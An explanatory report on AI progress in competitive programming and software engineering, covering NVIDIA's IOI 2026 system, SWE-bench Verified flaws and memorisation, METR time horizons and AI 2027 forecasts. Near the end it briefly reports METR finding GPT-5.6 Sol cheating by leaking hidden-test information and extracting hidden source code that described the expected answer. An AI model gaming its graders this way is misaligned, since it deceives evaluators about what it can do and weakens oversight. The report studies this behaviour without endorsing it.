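NVIDIA ran a system on the IOI 2026 problems while the contest was under way, before the organisers published them. It scored 535.4 out of 600. The best contestant scored 498.27, and gold required 361.12. Ficek and colleagues, who built the system, believe it is the first AI to outscore the best contestant on an IOI problem set. The IOI did not supervise the run or include it in the official ranking.

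Unlike OpenAI and Google, the team described each stage in enough detail to separate the contributions. They started with 22,000 problems from two decades of contests and online practice sites. They combined each problem's statement, tests and reference solutions into a package that could mark a program automatically, and discarded packages that gave inconsistent verdicts. They also removed the problems they planned to use for evaluation.

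The team then fine-tuned a small NVIDIA model, training it further to imitate 1.2 million worked solutions, including the reasoning, from a stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. In some examples, DeepSeek's model had to improve an earlier program, which prepared the small model for the correction stage described below.

The third step was reinforcement learning. The small model made 16 attempts at each problem, and a program earned a reward of 1 if it passed every test and 0 otherwise. Training then made attempts like the successful ones more likely. If all 16 attempts succeed or all fail, there is nothing to compare, so the model can only learn from problems it solves some of the time.

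The last stage, which the team named GenCorrect, changes how the model takes the contest and leaves the model itself as it was:

1. The model writes up to 200 programs for a problem.
2. The system groups similar programs together and submits one from each of ten groups.
3. The judge returns a score for each subtask, an easier version of the problem that earns part of the credit.
4. The model sees those scores and three of the earlier programs, and writes another batch.

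Five rounds of ten submissions use all 50 submissions the IOI allows. Sampling many programs and grouping them by behaviour dates back to AlphaCode in 2022, but the later rounds also use feedback from the judge.

| Stage | Small model's score on IOI 2025 | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Before contest training | 130 | |
| After fine-tuning | 280 | 150 |
| After reinforcement learning | 291 | 11 |
| With five rounds of GenCorrect | 468 | 177 |

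The gold threshold in 2025 was 438.3, so the small model would have missed gold by a wide margin without the last stage. The first round alone brought it to about 361 points, because the system could submit ten different programs. Feedback from the judge added the other 108. Reinforcement learning contributed little, but it started from a model that had already copied a much stronger one. When the team skipped fine-tuning, reinforcement learning raised the score by only about 19 points in 30 steps.

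For the live contest, NVIDIA used a model with 550 billion parameters, about 18 times as many as the small one. The team fine-tuned it on solutions by GLM-5.2 but lacked the resources for reinforcement learning on contest problems at that size. They also stored its parameters at lower precision, which made it 3.7 times as fast. This lowered its single-attempt score on the 2025 problem set by 6.6 percentage points, which the team accepted because the faster model could make many more attempts.

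In the fifth and final round, the model wrote 1,000 programs for each problem instead of 200. It also wrote test inputs and a script for ranking the programs, and the system submitted the ten that ranked highest.

A single live run could have been lucky. The team later made five more runs on the same problems with the standard version of GenCorrect. They averaged 521.7 points and ranged from 495.0 to 545.8. The average was higher than the best student's score, but at least one run fell just below it.

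### Reasoning, careful coding and computing power

In June 2025, *Humanity's Last Code Exam* compared models with the medal thresholds of past contests and found scores at silver level for the IOI and gold level for the ICPC. The same month, Zheng and colleagues tested 20 models, and all of them failed every hard problem. These findings are compatible because a contestant can win a medal without solving the hardest problems. The IOI gives partial credit, and nine solved problems out of 12 were enough for an ICPC gold in 2025.

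The medallists on Zheng and colleagues' team also compared 125 failed submissions by OpenAI's o3-mini with 125 by people of similar rating to see why programs failed. The model made 34 more errors than the people did in the logic of the algorithm, and 25 fewer in turning an algorithm into code. It also had 45 more programs that failed on the sample inputs printed in the problem, partly because it could not run code before submitting. The team concluded that high scores came largely from "implementation precision and tool augmentation" rather than better reasoning.

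The models were weakest on problems that depend on a single observation. In one of these, Alice and Bob take turns on a row of up to 500,000 red and blue cells. Alice paints two neighbouring cells white, at least one of which must be red. Bob does the same, but at least one of his must be blue. The first player who cannot move loses.

The player with more cells of their own colour wins. If the counts are equal, only the lengths of the stretches of alternating colours matter. A contestant can compute the values of short stretches by brute force and notice that, after the first hundred or so, they repeat every 34 cells. The program then takes about twenty lines, so coding skill is little help to someone who has not seen the pattern.

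The score of zero on the hard problems is roughly what o4-mini-high's results on easier problems would predict, which suggests that it doesn't reflect a special barrier. The hard problems are all rated above 3,000. Under the standard Elo formula, a contestant rated 2,116, like o4-mini-high, has about a 0.6% chance of solving a problem rated 3,000, and less for anything harder. Codesota's *LiveCodeBench Pro*, a table of published results, lists Gemini 3.1 Pro at 2,887 in 2026. The same formula gives it a 34% chance at 3,000 and 8% or 9% at 3,300. That is a large improvement, but the model would still be expected to fail most of the hard problems.

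Contest results are more direct evidence, and they count heavily against the view that AI systems win by coding carefully. Gemini's solution to problem C at the ICPC depended on finding the right way to look at the problem, and it came less than three months after the medallists' study. The 2026 AtCoder algorithm final is even stronger evidence, because OpenAI's system solved two problems that none of the 12 finalists solved, in a division where Dębiak said the problems demand a great deal of thought and relatively little coding. Zheng and colleagues were probably right about the models of early 2025, but their explanation does not fit the systems that won a year later.

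Heavy computation explains more of the success. NVIDIA used up to 760 graphics processors at once, and its system could write 1,800 programs for each problem in order to submit 50. Ficek and colleagues say that the contest compared a whole system with people under equal time and submission limits, but with unequal resources. The result shows that a well-funded team could beat the best student in August 2026, but not that one copy of the model, working through a problem once, would come close.

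*How Prompt Style Affects AI Accuracy and Speed in Competitive Programming* (Alarifi and Alam, 2026) tested a model without most of those advantages. GPT-5.5, at medium reasoning effort, was given three past IOI problems and allowed one submission with no feedback. Over 81 attempts at each problem, it averaged about 67, 31 and 25 points out of 100. It beat the average contestant on one problem and scored below the average gold medallist on all three. The student contestants could submit up to 50 times and see their results, so this comparison is unfair to the model, and three problems are too few to represent a whole contest. Still, the low scores are a reason not to expect contest-winning performance from one quick request.

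Special training matters less than the results of NVIDIA's small model suggest. Fine-tuning more than doubled that model's score because it started out weak, but the same kind of training raised the large model only from 45.5% to 50.7% on the 2025 paper, with one attempt per problem. GLM-5.2, which NVIDIA had not trained for contests, scored 66.0%. OpenAI also said it did not train its winning models for any particular contest. However, companies use programming problems to train their general models too. Google said it had trained Gemini on some of the hardest problems coders have faced.

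Success in one kind of contest has carried over to others. In a year, OpenAI went from competing only in AtCoder's heuristic division to winning both divisions, and NVIDIA's training on past contests improved its small model on every contest benchmark the team tried. However, all of these tasks come with a complete statement and an automatic judge, while programmers who repair existing software often have to work out for themselves what a correct result would be. In NVIDIA's tests, the value of correction depended on how detailed the judge's feedback was. At the IOI, where the judge scores each subtask, four rounds of feedback added 108 points to the small model's score. At the ICPC, where the judge only accepts or rejects a program, further rounds raised the average from 8.6 solved problems to 9.4 and then stopped helping.

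## Repairing real software and the SWE-bench Verified forecast for 2025

Professional programmers often change a large program that other people wrote, starting from a user's complaint that something doesn't work. SWE-bench, a 2023 benchmark, tests whether a model can do this. Its tasks come from 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub, a website where programmers store code, report faults and propose changes.

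For each task, the model gets a project's code from before a particular bug was fixed, along with the original bug report. It searches the files and edits the code. A grader then runs tests that the model never sees, and the model gets credit only if all of them pass. Some of the tests fail on the old code and pass only if the edit fixes the bug. Others already passed on the old code and check that the edit hasn't broken something else.

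One task is to fix a bug in SymPy, a computer algebra library. A user reported that `kernS`, a function that turns text into an algebraic expression, crashed on "(2*x)/(x-1)". The function had tried to use a variable called `kern` before giving it a value, and the report included the line where this happened. The model has to find the function, work out why this input reaches that line before `kern` has a value, and correct the code. A hidden test then runs `kernS` on the same text and checks that the result equals 2*x*/(*x* − 1).

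Many of the original tasks were less fair. For OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), 93 experienced Python developers screened 1,699 of them. Three developers checked each task, and OpenAI dropped it if any of them found a serious problem. The developers flagged 38.3% of the tasks for vague descriptions and 61.1% for tests that might reject a correct repair. In one task with such a test, a user complained that scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, ignored a setting called `copy`. The hidden test required a warning with the exact wording the project's programmers had chosen in a later discussion, which the model could not read.

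OpenAI released 500 of the remaining tasks in August 2024 as SWE-bench Verified. Its GPT-4o model scored 33.2% on them, compared with 16% on the original benchmark.

Most of the 500 tasks are small. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, report that the developers thought an experienced engineer could finish 39% of them in under 15 minutes and another 52% within an hour. Those estimates may be optimistic, since engineers who tried four of the 15-minute tasks took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. In the sample for METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), the human repairs changed about 17 lines on average, and the projects' maintainers would have rejected many of the AI changes that passed the tests. Almost half of the tasks come from the web framework Django. Brand and Denain thought a near-perfect score would be strong evidence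 that a model could fix small and medium faults in Python projects by itself, but not that it could design software.

### The AI Digest survey

AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, asked its readers to forecast the best SWE-bench Verified score by 31 December 2025. The survey also covered four other benchmarks, OpenAI's own risk ratings, AI companies' revenue and public concern about technology. It ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025 and had 421 respondents after data filtering (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025, *AI 2025 Forecasts*).

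AI Digest recruited them mainly through posts on X and its monthly newsletter, so they already followed AI closely. According to Epoch AI, which analysed the results with the organisers, 73% reported some professional or academic experience in AI, and four-fifths of those had five years or less. Half expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030, and 90% expected them by 2040. Three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction.

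The best score on SWE-bench Verified was 55% when the survey opened. The median forecast for the end of 2025 was 88%, and the result was 80.9%. The best system therefore failed 19.1% of the tasks, about 60% more than the 12% implied by the median forecast.

A general expectation of rapid progress doesn't explain the miss, because the group's median forecasts for other benchmarks were either close or too low. The median was within a point of the result on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. It was 12.6 points too low on OSWorld, which tests everyday computer use, and 20 points too low on Cybench, a set of tasks from security competitions. Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 forecast the benchmark results about as accurately as those who expected them later.

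Some of the best forecasters in the survey also overshot. Jonas Vollmer finished 10th of the 413 people ranked, but AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that SWE-bench Verified was his worst question relative to the others. Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who came third, wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that her forecasts had been too high on almost every benchmark. Ten forecasters from a Harvard AI safety student group did worse. When they answered Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on SWE-bench Verified* (2025) in February 2025, their median was 94.2%, and they gave only a 25% chance of a score below about 90.5%.

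The AI Digest respondents were better at judging their own uncertainty. They could add a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result, and 87% of the 146 valid ranges for this question contained it. But most of the 378 people who answered gave no valid range, and those who did may have been more careful.

### Why the median was too high

Respondents who explained their forecasts gave three main reasons for expecting a high score. They thought coding tasks suited the new reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. They expected AI companies to train specifically for this benchmark, since Anthropic often listed it first when announcing a model. They also argued that benchmark scores tend to rise quickly between a slow start and a plateau, and that scores on this one would level off at around 90%.

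Respondents who made the last argument often started from the wrong score. In December 2024, while the survey was open, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored 71.7%, and two-thirds of the ranked respondents made their forecasts after that. The organisers did not count this result because Binksmith and colleagues understood it to be the best of five attempts at each task. An engineer at work can't try five repairs against hidden tests and keep the one that passes. Counting only first attempts, the record at the end of December was 62%.

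A respondent who started from 71.7% needed to add 16.3 points to reach the median forecast. The eligible record rose by 18.9 points over 2025, from 62% to 80.9%. Some respondents may therefore have judged the pace of improvement about right but overshot because they started almost ten points too high. Others started too low, at 55%, because the organisers did not update the reference scores until several weeks into the survey.

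Epoch AI agreed with all three of the respondents' arguments and found it "slightly puzzling" that the score had not come closer to 90%. It doubted that faulty tasks had held the score down, since it estimated that only 5–10% were faulty. It suggested that the models might still fail on some problems, or that the result was partly due to chance, and advised forecasters not to change their views much.

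Epoch AI had also run many models on the benchmark, and 87% of the tasks had been solved by at least one of them. To reach the median forecast of 88%, a single system would have had to solve slightly more tasks than all those models combined. The 87% is not a strict limit, because a better model or better tools could raise it, but it suggests how demanding the forecast was.

The estimate of 5–10% came from Brand and Denain. They found 85 tasks that none of the five best systems of mid-2025 had solved, examined 40 of them, and judged 14 invalid. If the same share of all 85 were invalid, that would be about 6% of the benchmark. Including tasks that only one or two systems had solved raised the estimate to 10%.

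OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a larger audit that found more faults. At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that o3 had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 82 of the tasks (59.4%), or 16.4% of the benchmark. A system that failed all 82 could score at most 83.6%, not far above the 80.9% that settled the forecast. Faulty tasks probably held the score down more than Epoch AI thought.

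### Scores of 95% and remembered repairs

| Date | Best score on SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|
| November 2024 | 55% |
| End of December 2024 | 62% |
| May 2025 | 70% |
| End of December 2025 | 80.9% |
| April 2026 | 93.9% |
| June 2026 | 95.5% |

The 2026 scores are for two Anthropic models, Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Mythos 5, and come from a comparison by R&D World (2026). Anthropic gave a small number of users access to Mythos Preview in early April, according to *Behold Mythos!* (DeepLearning.AI), so the best score passed 88% no more than about three months after the survey's deadline. The respondents' forecast was therefore slightly too early, while most of the other forecasts about mathematics and coding were too late, and by a larger margin.

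A score of 95.5% also means that Mythos 5 passed many of the tasks that OpenAI's engineers had judged extremely difficult or impossible. One of the faulty tasks asks for an improvement to Pylint, a program that checks Python code. The hidden tests load a new function named `get_annotation`, but the task description doesn't mention that name. A good repair therefore fails unless the model gives the function the same name, either by chance or from memory.

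OpenAI found signs that models recall information from their training data. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a new Django setting called `edit_only`, which the task description did not specify. The model's written reasoning mentioned that Django had added this setting in about version 4.1.

OpenAI then had GPT-5 prompt GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every task, with up to 15 turns to draw out information about it. Each model could reproduce the original repair for at least some tasks. Given only a task's identification number, Gemini 3 Flash produced the repair for a fault in Django's username check, including the line numbers. This can happen without anyone cheating, because the projects are public and models learn from public code.

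OpenAI concluded that higher scores on SWE-bench Verified increasingly reflected how much of the benchmark a model had seen in training. In February 2026 it stopped reporting scores and asked other companies to do the same. Anthropic kept reporting them until at least June, but neither OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, from September, nor Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, from November, includes one. Vals AI has archived the benchmark, and Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* now carries the label "Flawed". Some other developers still used it in 2026, including Thinking Machines, which reported 77.6% for its open-weight model Inkling, according to Steel.dev's *SWE-bench Verified*.

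Differences in the software around the model also make scores harder to compare. Claude 3.7 scored 62.3% with one set of tools and 70.2% with another, and Epoch AI's scores rose significantly when it upgraded its tools in February 2026.

### SWE-bench Pro and later tests

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as the replacement. Researchers at Scale AI had introduced it in September 2025 with 1,865 longer tasks, according to Tessl, and 731 of them are public. OpenAI found far less evidence that models had memorised its answers, and no model could reproduce a complete repair from memory.

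The best score on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes a review that began with software flagging 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents working with a researcher judged 200 of them broken, and human engineers judged 249 broken, so OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was unsound. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* gives an example in which the task description asked for one space but the hidden test expected two.

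A score of 80.3% was possible because not every broken task is impossible. Some have lax tests that accept an incomplete repair, and models can sometimes guess what a strict test requires. The errors therefore both raise and lower scores. Another audit, *SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, put the share of unsolvable tasks at 15–24%. Even at 15%, a difference of a few points between strong models doesn't mean much.

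Both benchmarks reuse tests that programmers wrote to check one particular change after discussing it with each other, and those tests were never meant to recognise every correct solution. DeepSWE, made by the company Datacurve, avoids this problem by using tasks and graders made from scratch. Epoch AI describes 113 original tasks in 91 projects and five programming languages, with hand-written graders that check what the finished program does instead of how the model wrote it.

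DeepSWE initially separated the models well. In May 2026, GPT-5.5 scored 70%, sixteen points ahead of its nearest competitor, according to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*. By September, the six models in OpenAI's comparison all scored between 67.4% and 74.1% on a revised version. In November, FrontierCode 2.0 left more room for improvement, with Claude Fable 5.2 scoring 49.1% and its predecessor, Fable 5.1, scoring 32.4%.

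### Slow scores during fast progress

In the second half of 2025, scores rose much faster on SWE-bench Pro than on SWE-bench Verified, so Verified alone would have suggested that progress in coding was slowing. The best score on Verified rose six points in the six months to February 2026, from 74.9% to 80.9%. On Pro, the best score was 23.3% in the autumn, and SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.2-Codex advances software engineering with better reasoning and context understanding* (2025) reported that it had reached 56.4% by mid-December.

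Faulty tasks can produce this effect. If 16 of a benchmark's 100 tasks are impossible because of bad tests, a model that scores 62 fails 22 of the 84 sound tasks, and a later model that scores 81 fails only three. Failures on sound tasks fall by a factor of about seven, but total failures only halve, from 38 to 19. No model could score above 84, so a forecast of 88 would be wrong. The real benchmark's limit was less strict because models passed some of the faulty tasks, but the same effect would have slowed the rise in its scores in 2025.

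SWE-bench Verified also can't show much progress on longer tasks, because most of its tasks are short. The developers estimated that only 45 of the 500 would take an engineer more than an hour, so a model that can already do all the shorter ones can gain at most nine percentage points by learning to do longer ones. By the end of 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 could complete about half of the programming tasks that take a skilled person 4 hours and 49 minutes, according to METR figures that Cotra quoted. SWE-bench Verified has only three tasks that the developers expected to take more than four hours.

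METR's measure grew much faster than the SWE-bench Verified score in 2025. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that the length of tasks that models could handle doubled roughly every three and a half months, or grew about elevenfold over the year. Its author had also found several successive coding models better than expected, during a period when the survey's median forecast for SWE-bench Verified was too high.

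## Forecasts of a superhuman coder and the evidence from software work

Some forecasters have predicted when AI will be able to do all the programming at an AI company, a much larger job than the small repairs tested by SWE-bench Verified. The best-known date comes from *AI 2027*, a scenario that former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In the scenario, a leading company develops a "superhuman coder" in 2027 and uses it to speed up its research.

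Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) defined the term in *Timelines Forecast*, a companion to the scenario. A company has a superhuman coder if it can use 5% of its computing budget to run 30 copies of an AI for each of its research engineers, and each copy does the coding tasks in AI research 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. A company with 200 research engineers would run 6,000 copies, and each would do in one hour what takes the best engineer 30 hours. The copies must cover every researcher's specialty, but people can still choose the experiments.

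### Where the date of 2027 came from

Some of the models behind *AI 2027* gave a median of 2027 for a superhuman coder, but the forecasters' overall medians, which also allowed for factors outside the models, were later. Jurkovic's was 2028, Lifland's was 2030, and forecasters from the company FutureSearch gave 2033. Lifland's 80% range ran from 2026 to beyond 2050. The year 2027 was one of the most likely single years, but a long tail of later possibilities made the medians later. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* says that several newspapers overstated the delay by comparing the old most likely year with a new median.

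One of Lifland and Jurkovic's two models extended METR's measurements of task length. In early 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had an 80% success rate on tasks that take a skilled person 15 minutes. Jurkovic thought a superhuman coder would need the same success rate on tasks of about 250 working hours, or a month and a half. That is a thousandfold increase in task length, or ten doublings. Lifland and Jurkovic's median estimate was one doubling every 4.5 months, so ten doublings would take 45 months and end in December 2028.

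But Jurkovic also gave a 40% chance, and Lifland 45%, that each doubling would take 10% less time than the one before. Ten doublings would then take about 29 months and end in August 2027. On this assumption the required length hardly matters, because even infinitely many doublings would take only 45 months. Much of the case for 2027 therefore depended on whether growth would accelerate, and they had few data points to judge that.

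In December 2025 they reported that a bug in their other model had exaggerated how much AI would speed up research on the way to a superhuman coder. The bug changed the model's median by about nine months. Lifland had already put his own median later than either model's because he expected errors he hadn't found.

### Revisions through 2026

The forecasters later switched to a slightly easier milestone, the "automated coder". A company reaches it when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software. In November 2026 they focused on a harder milestone, the "superhuman AI researcher". A company reaches this one when it would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI.

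| Date of forecast | Milestone | Median |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | Jurkovic 2028, Lifland 2030, FutureSearch 2033 |
| December 2025 | Automated coder | Kokotajlo late 2029, Lifland early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Kokotajlo mid-2028, Lifland mid-2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | During 2027, according to all the authors |

During 2025, Lifland moved his forecast date later by almost two years, even though the new milestone was easier. By April 2026 he had reversed most of that change. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) attributes the reversal mainly to faster growth in METR's measurements. Claude Opus 4.6 also impressed Kokotajlo so much that he lowered his estimate of the task length an automated coder would need from three years to one year.

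The November revision followed METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI alone had made progress about 1.7 times as fast. Even the most aggressive of their August forecasts had given this speedup less than a 4% chance by November, a surprise of more than 4.6 bits.

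The previous forecast missed badly within three months, which is a reason to be wary of its replacement. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the estimate that changed the forecasters' minds. The new dates assume that nobody deliberately slows development. All the medians in the table are still in the future, so none can be scored yet.

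### The share of code that AI writes

At the Council on Foreign Relations in March 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a forecast with a much earlier deadline. He expected AI to be writing 90% of code in three to six months and essentially all of it in twelve. He said programmers would still have to specify what they wanted and make the main design decisions.

Both deadlines have passed, but Amodei did not say whose code he meant. In October 2025 he said the 90% figure was already true within Anthropic and at some companies it worked with, which is a much narrower claim than one about code in general. In February 2026, Google's parent company told investors that AI agents wrote about half of its code and its engineers then reviewed it. If a leading AI developer was only at half, the forecast came too early for the industry, though it may have been right about Anthropic.

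The share of code written by AI is also a poor measure of how much work AI has taken over. Suppose an engineer spends 30% of the week writing code and the rest reading it, talking to colleagues and deciding what to build. If AI does 90% of the writing and needs no supervision, the engineer saves 27% of the week and gets about 1.4 times as much done. Any time spent checking the AI's code reduces that gain. A company where AI writes 90% of the code can therefore still be far from having an automated coder.

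### Task length and Cotra's forecast

METR's measure of task length is closer to actual software work. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR estimates how long each task takes a human expert, then fits a curve to each model's results that relates its chance of success to that time. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. Its chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The model can finish a task much faster than a person, so a ten-hour horizon doesn't mean that it works for ten hours.

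In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra forecast the longest 50% time horizon that METR would report by the end of the year. The record at the time was just under five hours. She wrote on Planned Obsolescence that her median was 24 hours, her 20th percentile 15 hours and her 80th percentile around 40 hours. Opus 4.6 soon reached about 12 hours, according to *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026). By early March, Cotra, who now works at METR, thought her forecast was clearly too low.

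METR needed new tasks to measure such long horizons, because most of the tasks in its original calculation had taken people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), that public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. On coding and optimisation, the models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR had tested, but they were weaker where the work called for judgement. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

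The 27-hour horizon is only slightly above Cotra's median, so her January forecast looks more accurate in December than it did in March. A longer horizon could still appear before the year ends. METR also changed the tasks, which Cotra had expected but had not tried to account for in her forecast.

The number is also uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to account for uncertainty in how long each task takes a person. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The November figure could therefore be anywhere between 12 and 62 hours, a wider range than Cotra's.

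Growth since 2025 is also evidence about the assumption behind AI 2027. The 50% horizon was about an hour in March 2025. If it had doubled every 4.5 months, it would have reached about 22 hours by November 2026. If each doubling had taken 10% less time than the one before, starting from 4.5 months, it would have reached about 48 hours. The measured 27 hours is closer to the steady rate, although the comparison is rough because the tasks changed.

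In 2023, Steinhardt guessed that a model of 2030 could work unaided for several human days. The guess does well on this measure, since public models reached 27 hours, which is more than three working days, at least three years early. However, they succeed at tasks of that length only half the time, and the tasks have clear instructions and checkable answers.

### What maintainers accept

Code that passes its tests can still be code that a project's maintainers would reject. In a study of SWE-bench repairs, METR asked four maintainers from three open-source projects to review 296 AI-written changes as if deciding whether to add them to the project. Reviewers are strict with human work too, so METR also had them judge 47 human repairs that the projects had already accepted, and they approved 68% of them.

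METR scored models relative to that rate. If maintainers approved 34% of a model's changes, for example, the model would score 50%, because they approved human programmers' changes twice as often. After this adjustment, maintainers would still have rejected about half of the AI changes that passed the automatic tests. Their objections included poor code quality and failure to follow a project's conventions.

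Programmers can usually revise a rejected change after reading the reviewer's comments, but the models had only one attempt. The models also dated from mid-2024 to late 2025. The result is therefore good evidence that test scores overstated how much finished work those models could deliver, but weak evidence about what newer models can do with a reviewer's help.

### Trials of developers' speed

METR measured how AI affected programmers' speed in a randomised trial in 2025. It recruited 16 experienced developers who worked on large open-source projects they knew well. The developers listed 246 tasks they needed to do anyway, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%. They took 19% longer with it, but afterwards they believed it had cut their time by 20%.

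These were unusually hard conditions for an AI assistant. The developers knew their projects well enough to need little help navigating them, and the projects had high standards that nobody had fully written down. The tools also dated from early 2025.

By contrast, in a follow-up with later tools that METR published in February 2026, developers from the first trial were about 18% faster with AI, and new recruits were about 4% faster. The uncertainty range for each estimate included no effect. The design had also become harder to carry out, because between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. AI would probably have helped most on those tasks, and METR thought the true gain was larger than it had measured.

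Surveys suggest much larger gains. AI Futures Project cites an April 2026 survey in which Anthropic's staff estimated, on average, that AI made them four times as productive. In a similar survey of heavy users in September 2025, the estimate was only 1.25 times. Developers in METR's first trial misjudged AI's effect on their speed by about 40 percentage points, so staff estimates are weak evidence of the actual speed-up. The rise between the surveys is harder to dismiss, since bias alone would explain it only if the bias had grown a great deal in seven months. But the two figures are not directly comparable, because the earlier one is a median from a selected group and the later one is a different kind of average.

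This disagreement greatly affects forecasts of an automated coder. In a simple model from August 2026, Kokotajlo estimated that AI made programmers twice as fast and that the gain above normal speed doubled every five months. He guessed that an automated coder would correspond to a 20-fold speed-up. The gain would therefore have to grow from 1 to 19, which would take just over four doublings, until spring 2028. Starting from the survey's fourfold speed-up instead would give September 2027, and starting from the trial's lowest estimate, 1.04 times, would give spring 2030.

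### Paid freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) tests AI agents on 240 projects that clients had already paid freelancers to do. The projects took the freelancers a mean of 29 hours and a median of 11.5 hours. Some involve games or data analysis, but many are outside software, including architectural drawings, animation, product design and audio production.

An agent receives the client's brief and files and has to deliver the finished work. Human reviewers then judge whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good as the freelancer's version. This avoids the main weakness of automatic tests, which miss flaws that a reviewer can notice, such as a missing window in a drawing or an ugly layout.

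The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects in October 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%, while Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra each scored about 21%.

That is a very fast rise on work that people judge by eye and ear, and it counts against the idea that AI has improved only where a computer can check the answer. It is less direct evidence about a superhuman coder. Some of the gain may come from better handling of images, video and sound, which software engineers seldom need. Freelancers also usually make something new and hand it over, whereas a software engineer may work with the same code for years. Even the best agent fell short of the freelancer on most projects.

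### How engineering differs from a contest

Engineers often start from a vague request. A shop's manager might report only that some orders go missing. The engineer has to find out which orders, whether the shop's software or the payment company is at fault, and what should happen to customers who have already paid. Much of the work is done before anyone could write the kind of problem statement that a programming contestant receives.

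Changing existing code is also harder than writing a contest program, which may be twenty lines long and which nobody needs the next day. A change to a large system has to work with hundreds of thousands of lines that other people wrote, and it should leave the system easy to change again. A program that copies the same rule into five places can pass every test today and cause a fault next year when somebody updates only four of them.

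Lifland and Jurkovic tried to quantify these differences. Their second model started from an AI that had mastered RE-Bench, a set of automatically scored engineering tasks from AI research. They estimated how many more months it would take, at the 2024 pace of progress, to overcome each remaining obstacle.

| Remaining obstacle | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month-long tasks with clear instructions and tests | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
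| Systems of more than 500,000 lines | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Vague instructions and no tests supplied | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several connected projects at once | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| An AI company's own specialised projects | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Speed and cost of a superhuman coder | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything overlooked | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |

FutureSearch was the most optimistic about task length, which METR measures. It gave a later date overall mainly because it expected handling large systems, missing feedback and unforeseen problems to take much longer. In *Superhuman coding in AI 2027*, Schwarz likewise attributes the gap between FutureSearch's median of 2033 and the other two medians to different views of what building such a system would require. The results so far fit FutureSearch's concern about feedback, since METR found the models strong on tasks with checkable answers and weak at designing useful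 evaluations.

Checking long tasks is also expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that adding 50 tasks that each take a person 32 hours, with two people per task, would take 3,200 hours of specialist work. That would easily cost more than a million dollars, not counting the cost of designing the tasks. The expense also makes long tasks harder to use in training, because reinforcement learning requires checking a very large number of attempts.

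A model can exploit the automatic checks used to grade its work. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same software. Some of the model's intermediate submissions included code that revealed information about the hidden tests, and in another task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The measured time horizon depended heavily on how METR treated these attempts.

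### Two views of the gap

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) argues that forecasts based on clean tests are far from what happens inside AI companies. Naam compared these forecasts with data from OpenAI and Google on their own research work. At an 80% success rate, task lengths estimated from METR's measure were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The lengths implied by the original AI 2027 scenario were more than 110 times as long as either company's figure.

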